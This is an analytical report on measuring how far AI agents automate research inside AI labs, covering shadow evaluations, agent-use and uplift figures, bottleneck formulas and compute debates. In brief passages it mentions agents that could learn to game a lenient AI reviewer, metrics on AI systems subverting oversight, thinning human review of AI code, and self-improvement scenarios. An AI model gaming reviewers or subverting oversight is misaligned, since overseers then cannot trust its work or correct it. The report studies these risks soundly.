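A more basic gap is that no person attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors had months and used far more computing power, so the rejections show that the agents missed the standard of a top conference, but not that a good researcher would have beaten them in a week. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and the reasoning, not to the amount of work, and that the Opus agents didn't use the resources they had. A shortage of time is therefore unlikely to explain the worst mistakes. Testing people under the same deadline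 would still show how often they make those mistakes.

### Whether models can judge research

If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, a lab could use its verdicts to train better research agents. The shadow evaluations don't show whether the agents' built-in reviewer can do this. It never accepted a draft, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

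The AI Scientist's reviewer offers a better check, because Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with those of a real conference. On papers from 2025, it was right 66% of the time when accepted and rejected papers counted equally, which matches the agreement between human committees at NeurIPS. However, it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees. An agent that learned to satisfy this reviewer could therefore get a lot of weak work accepted.

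Anthropic has tested a smaller judgement, choosing what to do next in a research session. It collected sessions in which one of its staff had taken a wrong turn, showed a model everything up to that point, and asked for the next step. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the person's choice 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51% in November 2025, and the best result in 2024 was 22%.

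These were real decisions made in a leading lab, and the improvement has been fast. But Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers across a normal week. Sensible next steps also may not add up to a good project. In the shadow evaluations, the agents reran experiments and added checks when reviewers asked for them, but they never reconsidered the project as a whole.

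Anthropic calls the result an early signal, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives some reason for caution. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or different in kind. Some of the apparent discoveries were cases of the model reliably carrying out an approach that a person had specified.

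### How much originality AI research needs

Clark thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. Like Anthropic, he thinks most progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. He adds that a lot of research consists of rerunning old experiments with new settings, which AI can also choose. Clark doesn't think AI can invent radical new ideas yet, but he expects it could advance the field more slowly without them.

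Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect agents to bring quick gains wherever success is easy to check, such as in making existing models cheaper to run. They don't believe these gains will speed up AI research broadly, because the work that requires judgement would go no faster than before.

The two sides are partly arguing about different abilities. Clark's case concerns originality, but the agents first failed at designing a fair test and interpreting a disappointing result. Their hypotheses were similar to those the human authors had started from. Routine research also requires fair tests and careful interpretation, because a lab that tries even an unoriginal training method on a few badly chosen examples may discard it when it actually works. So even if Clark is right that great ideas are rarely needed, agents would have to get better at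 judging evidence before they could run a research programme alone.

However, an improvement to a model doesn't have to be new, as a conference paper does. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, marked it down partly because the alarm it recommended was close to published methods. A lab wouldn't care about that if the alarm worked, but the alarm's accuracy score fell from 0.76 on artificial changes to 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork. Kirgis and colleagues concede that open-ended skills of the kind they tested may not be essential to automating a lab's research.

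Clark has said that if no model can train its own successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental flaw that only human invention can fix. His argument would look weaker even before then if agents kept improving on scored tasks but kept failing shadow evaluations, or if people turned out to have supplied most of the ideas behind OpenAI's recent models.

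Agents that regularly passed shadow evaluations would most directly challenge Kapoor and Narayanan's view. The team plans to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and would like to bring in researchers who expect the opposite result. If agents passed, that would answer the objection about judgement, but Kapoor and Narayanan would still want to know whether computing power or real-world data had become the next limit. They would find it harder to explain labs making broad advances with agents that still failed these tests, because this kind of judgement would then matter less than they think.

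## Measuring automation inside an AI lab

Tests on chosen problems can show what agents can do, but not how much of a lab's daily research they have taken over. Only the labs have that information, and in 2026 they began to publish some of it. The easiest figures to collect, such as the share of code that AI writes, are the weakest evidence. Estimates of how much faster a lab is improving its models are much more direct evidence, but they are far harder to make. Most of the figures come from companies that measure themselves and choose what to release.

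### Code written by AI

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% for new code at Google.

These shares don't show whether anyone is getting more done. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. If she now writes 20 and an agent writes 80, the AI share is 80% and the total hasn't changed. If she still writes 100 and the agent adds 400, the share is also 80%, but the total is five times as large. The measure also counts a line of code for a throwaway chart the same as a line changed in the training code.

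The volume of code is more informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, worked out what this implies for uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total output. In his simplest model,

uplift = M^β

where M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. So even if all the new code is as good as the old, eight times as much code means less than three times as much research.

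Kwa also varied how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning. Over a wide range of assumptions, the uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91, because the changes in coding speed and in time spent coding nearly cancel out. If planning were a tight bottleneck, researchers would cut back on coding, so only a 23-fold speed-up per hour could explain eight times as much code. If code could largely replace planning, they would code most of the day, and a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

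The quality of the code matters more. In a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.3 to 2.7. If AI also needs 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. One example at METR was a tool that maps how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone. However, he got the value of β by asking people what seemed reasonable, and he assumes that researchers code because it helps their research, not because working with agents is fun.

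OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August 2026. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so researchers might have run more experiments anyway.

### Agent hours and spending

In September and November 2026, OpenAI published reports on its use of agents. In the September report, OpenAI compared the agents' running time with the hours people worked. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total hours people worked.

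Agent use continued to grow. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian account of the November report, gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. The Spanish-language news site Infobae says the figure is per calendar day and the rise began in May. For a researcher who works five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays per working day.

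The September figure may not be equivalent to three additional researchers, although *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) remarks that it may sound that way. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach logs as many hours as one that solves the problem. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at busy times, and over a tenth were running at least 16. If those agents work on the same problem, the later ones may add little, as METR found with the NanoGPT speedrun.

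OpenAI also reports how much each researcher's agents would cost at the prices it charges API customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* supplies the September figures:

| Daily agent use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

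At list prices, the median researcher's agents now cost twice as much as a human researcher's eight-hour day, which comes to $1,200 at the $150 an hour that METR used. OpenAI's actual cost is probably lower. Spending can also rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if the agents do no more work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agent output for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. OpenAI doesn't claim a comparable gain in its research, and it expects overall progress to lag behind such measures.

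Some of the most convincing evidence in the September report is that researchers seem to ask colleagues for less technical help. They post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for it, and OpenAI hasn't found that they are asking people elsewhere instead. Several teams noticed fewer researchers coming to their troubleshooting sessions, and one team stopped holding them. These changes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the agents, but they only show that agents are good at fixing technical problems.

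### Success on real tasks

OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. An AI classifier judges the outcome of each session. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an unclear outcome and groups the remaining tasks by how long they would probably take a person. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

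In November, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely by type of work:

| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
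| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. A change in the mix of tasks can raise the overall success rate even if the agents get no better at any of them. Suppose researchers give agents equal numbers of monitoring and inference-code tasks. At the rates in the table, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to about 66%. The success rate can also fall when an agent improves, because researchers trust it with harder problems.

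OpenAI acknowledges the problem. It reported in September that the use of agents had grown notably for technical help and monitoring, which have the highest success rates in the table. Some of the improvement since March therefore probably comes from a change in the mix of work. OpenAI could find out how much by giving each new model the same set of old tasks.

Between August and October, agents succeeded at 58% of analysis tasks but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. This is surprising because agents in the shadow evaluations handled the engineering well and often misjudged the evidence. Selection may also explain this difference, since OpenAI's researchers probably delegate small analysis jobs, such as summarising the results of one experiment, and keep the harder judgements for themselves.

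The classifier can also miss errors. TechRadar notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

According to the November figures, agents working alone in October still failed at nearly two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI can still say that its "research intern" handles tasks of a few days, but only because its definition allows for human direction.

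### Work that AI "leads"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an attempt to measure the share of all the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

This measures automation better than a count of agent hours does, because it covers many kinds of work and considers who does most of each task. But a task counts only once it passes the threshold. If many tasks were just short of it in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all past it, so the jump to 26% may exaggerate the change in people's daily work. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the tasks. Outside researchers could check whether the ratings were too high by rating a sample of the same tasks.

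### Who had the ideas

An agent could lead a large share of tasks and still contribute none of the ideas that make a new model better. For the November report, OpenAI asked its researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea they identified. Models had helped implement the ideas.

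This had begun to change by GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on the same day as the report. According to Infobae, pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. For both models, the researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

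This is some evidence against Clark's view that AI research needs little originality, although the routine work he has in mind would not appear on a list of core ideas.

Credit is also hard to divide after a long conversation, and researchers have a reason to remember the best ideas as their own. They can also err the other way, as Anthropic's staff did when they overrated Mythos Preview's contributions. A lab could get better evidence by recording ideas as they come up, including those it rejects, and noting who or what proposed each one.

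Some of OpenAI's researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs careful review before anyone scales it up. Earlier in 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also said he wouldn't let AI design a whole system, though it could do in a weekend experiments that once took him a week to code (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*). One of the researchers in the November report still thought he was better than agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he had no confidence that this would last.

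### What people believe about their uplift

Agent hours, task success and similar figures are stand-ins for uplift. The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, and Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes one that METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. METR then allowed AI on a random selection of the tasks and compared how long the tasks took with and without it.

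The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They used early-2025 tools on projects they had known for an average of five years, so the slowdown doesn't show how today's agents would affect their speed. The more lasting finding is that they misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

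Such trials have since become harder to run. Kwa says that METR could not measure more recent uplift this way because developers preferred to use AI. Surveys are now the main source of uplift estimates, and their results depend heavily on the question asked.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. That is a large gain in speed, but it adds little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project and the researcher would have skipped it without AI. The median answer for speed was 3x. On three differently worded questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

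Even these answers may be too high. Seven people reported a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

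Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, cites a Slack poll of 130 people in which the median self-reported uplift in output was 4x in March 2026. The same document puts the increase in Anthropic's overall pace of progress "well short of" a doubling. Both figures could be right, because overall progress also depends on computing power. But METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are comparing how long their current tasks would take with and without AI. That would inflate their estimates, since many of those tasks are worth doing only because AI makes them quick.

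OpenAI's November survey asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Roughly, if a team of 60 with agents is as good as a team of 100 without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people. That falls within the range METR found for value, although the choice in OpenAI's survey was hypothetical.

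In a smaller OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer combined with a 2024 model. The result doesn't show how strongly they preferred it. OpenAI has also concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra is the first such model it has released outside the company.

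METR recommends that labs ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased about the gains than people describing their own work.

### An outside review of Anthropic

METR has also examined whether Anthropic's models are improving faster. Between mid-August and late October 2026, it reviewed the lab's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though labs give it access to their models.

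METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Given the other uncertainties, it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

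METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, and estimated that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Staff told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants and that the models' fully autonomous work contributed less.

In informal Slack polls, by contrast, staff using the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

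Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several weaknesses in METR's own estimate too. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow during the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

The result also depends on models that the public can't see. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7x in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

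Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what is driving the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

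OpenAI's figures don't show a comparable jump. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the leading models since late 2024. But OpenAI's models score higher on its version than on the original, and these figures don't compare OpenAI's own progress before and after it adopted agents. They therefore neither confirm nor contradict what METR found at Anthropic.

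### What labs could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. They don't expect any of them to be reliable alone, so they suggest reading several together. The main ones fall into four groups:

| Question | Metrics |
|---|---|
| What could AI automate? | Tests on research tasks; randomised trials comparing people and AI |
| How much does it automate in practice? | Staff surveys; use of AI in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time |
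| Is the organisation changing? | Number of researchers; how the lab divides its compute; capital share of research spending; lists of what AI systems have permission to do |
| Are people still in control? | Later reviews of whether oversight caught errors; incidents in which AI systems subverted it |

The capital share is the part of research spending that goes to things like chips instead of staff. It should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if a lab did larger training runs, so the number of researchers helps distinguish the two causes. Data on how researchers spend their time would improve estimates like Kwa's, which rely on a guess about how much of the job was coding. Chan and colleagues would consider it a serious warning if a lab used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work.

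They also want labs to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. According to OpenAI's November report, documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, as new staff joined and existing researchers moved into the area. But this figure measures human effort, so it doesn't show whether agents are as useful for safety research as for capabilities research.

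Labs may not want to publish some of these numbers, for commercial reasons. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly releasing only industry-wide totals, and that auditors see some of the more sensitive data. A regulator could then check a claim like METR's without Anthropic revealing to competitors how it achieved the speed-up.

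## Estimating how much faster tasks speed up research as a whole

When an agent does one task ten times faster than a person, the rest of the project still takes as long as before, so the whole project speeds up by less than ten times. The overall gain depends on how much of the work agents can speed up, and on whether a lab can use more of that work to make up for shortages elsewhere.

### The bottleneck formula

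Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI. Agents then speed up a share f of the work by a factor s, and people do the remaining 1 − f at their old pace. The agents' share now takes f/s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For example, if agents do 60% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its old time, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Even if the agents worked instantly, the 40% done by people would still take as long as before, so the speed-up would be only 2.5 times.

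Once agents are fast, giving them more of the work helps more than making them faster. At a hundred times human speed, the agents in this example would still give a speed-up of just under 2.5. If they stayed at ten times human speed but could do 80% of the work, the speed-up would be 3.6. The same calculation is useful for checking large claims. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. With a fixed mix of work, that is possible only if agents have sped up at least 92% of what those people used to do.

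Failures also add time. Suppose agents succeed at 46% of their tasks, the rate OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The agents' share now takes 0.6 × (0.046 + 0.54), or about 0.35, and the speed-up drops to 1.3. A failure may add less time than this if one hint corrects the agent, or more if nobody notices it for a month.

The formula also assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, which is too strict. A researcher who can't decide between two designs can have agents build both, so extra coding makes up for some missing judgement. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks as a separate quantity, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them. Economists often measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes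 how easily one input can replace another. A standard version of the formula that includes it is

speed-up = ((1 − f) + f × s^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0 this is the bottleneck formula again, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes s^f. With f still at 60%, it gives:

| σ | Speed-up if agents are 10 times faster | Speed-up if agents are instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 4.0 | No limit |
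| 2 | 6.4 | No limit |

Kwa's simplest estimate of uplift from coding agents corresponds to σ = 1. This is why he gets a gain of 2.8 when coding is half the job, although a fixed mix of work would cap the gain at 2.

### How much of the gain survives in ordinary software

Nobody outside the labs has measured σ for AI research well, but good data exist for ordinary software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the time of adoption were using it privately. The table shows output after developers adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, as a multiple of output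 without these tools.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at the later stages, and estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between what AI produces and the human effort that follows at 0.25. They also found that new apps had become more common across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four.

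If AI research had the same σ, the example above would give a speed-up of 2.5, with a ceiling of 3.4. But the number of releases is an imperfect measure of progress, because a developer can put more into each release without releasing more often. The developers also chose whether to adopt the tools, and the study couldn't measure software quality directly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a single company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. Output per engineer first reached about double the baseline in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with practice. The gain was largest in newer code and barely present in the oldest.

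The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so He and colleagues regard the result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge agents by a team's first few weeks with them.

### Human review and judgement

The extra code at that company doubled each reviewer's load. Within months of the mandate, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. People increasingly approved changes without comment. The lighter review did no obvious damage, since engineers undid or repaired merged changes no more often than before.

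*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a related pattern in public AI code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very productive accounts may be responsible for it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

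A lab can therefore ease the review bottleneck by reviewing less, but unnoticed errors are more of a risk in research than in ordinary software. Customers usually complain about a faulty product, while a faulty experiment may just produce a wrong number, leading the team to build on a method that doesn't work. Counting reversed changes would miss these errors.

Judgement is harder to skip. Agents in the shadow evaluations solved the engineering problems but chose weak experiments and misread the results. When experiments become easier to build, researchers also have more results to interpret, much as the reviewers had more code to read. Even if judgement is a small share of the work, it can severely limit the overall speed-up. If it took a tenth of researchers' time before AI and agents can't help with it, research can become at most ten times faster, assuming the mix of work stays fixed.

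### Waiting for training runs

Faster agents don't make a training run finish sooner. Epoch AI assumed that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days. In a separate analysis, it found that training time for leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be a poor use of money, and the trend would reach that length around 2027.

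Experiments are much shorter, but waiting still matters when each one depends on the last. Suppose a team needs three trials in a row, each with two weeks of preparation and one week of training. If agents prepare ten times faster, the total falls from nine weeks to 3.6, a 2.5-fold speed-up. If the trials don't depend on one another, the team can run all three at once and wait only a week for training, though the number of chips limits how many trials it can run together. Agents can also reduce waiting by restarting runs that crash overnight.

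### How labs divide their research compute

Labs already use most of their research chips for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments and other research.

The estimate combines press reports with a good deal of inference. Reports based on investor documents put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research figure $2 billion for 2024. It then estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run from the likely number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price, and used a rougher method for the other models.

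Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Without its Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of computation is probably higher than their share of spending.

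OpenAI's split may have changed a lot since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute that goes to running coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. They found no public data on how much any lab spends on running agents for research.

A large experiment budget suggests how much labs value compute, though it doesn't prove that compute is the bottleneck. If a lab divides its budget well, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would mean that 1% more labour adds about 0.33% to research effort. If the elasticity stayed at a third, doubling research effort on the same chips would take eight times as much labour. A gain in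 how fast people work therefore overstates the gain in research.

### Whether labour can replace compute

The elasticity stays constant only if σ between labour and compute is exactly 1. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a lab with enough agents could make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra agents help less and less because they all have to wait for the same hardware.

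Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is true from the choices of four labs: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs can easily replace people with chips, they should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated

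ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The result was σ = 2.58, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes.

They then changed one assumption. As models grow, a convincing experiment may have to grow too, so the relevant input could be the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of its largest model. Compute has become cheaper, but the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. With the same data, this version gave σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, the inputs would be perfect complements, and extra labour would add nothing unless the lab could also run more large experiments.

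The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and many of the wages are estimates. The biggest weakness is the estimate of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had a reported figure only for OpenAI in 2024, when the ratio of research to training spending was 1:3, and they applied that ratio to every lab and year. The number of large experiments a lab could run is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption makes that number constant across the data. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The reported "training" spending also seems to include a lot of experimentation, since Epoch AI attributes only about $500 million of OpenAI's 2024 total to final runs.

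*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model that divides research into human-only and automatable tasks. The paper leaves the question open. It notes that experimental compute may be a strong complement to labour but doesn't include compute in the model.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could answer the question themselves by randomly varying how much labour and compute each team gets, perhaps using agents as the extra labour to save money. Labs could also, more cheaply, ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone would add almost nothing, compute is probably the tighter limit.

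### Getting more from each experiment

People who doubt the compute bottleneck reply that agents can also reduce the compute that experiments need. A better researcher drops bad ideas before testing them, designs experiments that answer several questions, and stops failing runs early. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement and better selection raises that to one in five, each improvement needs half as much compute.

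Small trials can save far more. Whitfill and Wu point out that a lab able to predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size could run 1,000 of them with the resources needed for one full-scale experiment. Human researchers already do this to some extent, so agents would speed up research only if they predicted better than people can. Also, some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones.

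How much testing careful thought can save depends on the problem. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) compares research to searching for high ground hidden by clouds. A good researcher can infer where to look if the land has some underlying structure, but if the height of each spot is unrelated to its neighbours', intelligence doesn't help and the only way to make progress is to test more spots.

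AI research clearly has some structure, or small trials would be useless. But the agents in published tests mostly haven't used that structure to save compute. The alignment agents tried about 150 methods per problem, and experiments made up most of the cost of METR's NanoGPT runs. This approach saves people's time by using more chips, while the reply requires agents to use fewer. Agents might use less compute if a test rewarded it.

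### Picking the low apples

The formulas so far assume that agents stay equally useful as a project continues. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop that assumption. Their model is a mathematical version of METR's apple-picking comparison, in which each apple is a possible improvement. If people can reach the whole tree and agents only a share λ of the apples, the share still on the tree is

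apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which a given amount of spending finds apples. No amount of spending on agents alone gets the total below 1 − λ.

Suppose agents can make half of the possible discoveries in a field, and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. A lab should first spend only on agents. Once they have made eight-ninths of the discoveries within their reach, the rest are so hard to find that the next dollar is equally well spent on a person. After that, all new money should go to people. The agents will have made 44% of all the discoveries very cheaply, but people will then find a given share of the remaining ones no faster than they did before.

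Most models of AI-assisted research predict that a better agent permanently raises the rate of progress. In this model, each new generation of agents produces a single jump in progress, then runs out of improvements it can find. Labs release new agents so often that a series of these jumps could look like steady acceleration to outside observers.

Cunningham and Shetty's examples fit this picture fairly well. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, let an agent adjust the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. He had missed all of the changes it kept, but most were adjustments to settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people invented Muon, which cut training time by 21%, while the early contributions from AI systems were worth about 1% each. Cunningham and Shetty estimate only loosely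 what agents could add to a well-studied problem in March 2026. They put it at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

The model covers only agents working alone, so it leaves out the help they give people. It also assumes a fixed number of apples, but a human discovery can create new ones, as when someone invents a training algorithm that agents can then tune. Progress would then depend on how quickly people come up with such ideas, and agents may help them do that faster. Some areas may also have more low-hanging apples than others. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and agent software, where trials are cheap, and worse at pre-training.

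### What divides the experts

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on these questions for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently.

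In the "explosion" picture, agents take over an ever larger share of the work, and faster progress soon enables them to do the parts they couldn't do at first. In the formula, f approaches 1 and the ceiling disappears. In the "fizzle" picture, automation grows in the same way, but each improvement takes so much more research than the last that capabilities still level off. Others expected f to stop rising because agents never learn some essential part of the job, such as devising a new research programme. In the "expanding pie" picture, research keeps requiring new kinds of human work, so people stay central even if progress is very fast.

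The main disagreement is over whether the tasks agents can already do resemble the ones they can't. People who think they do take each newly automated task as a sign that the rest will follow, while others think agents are succeeding only at tasks that are unusually easy to specify and check, and expect progress to stall once those run out. Similarly, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could conclude that they lacked general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software that someone would soon fix.

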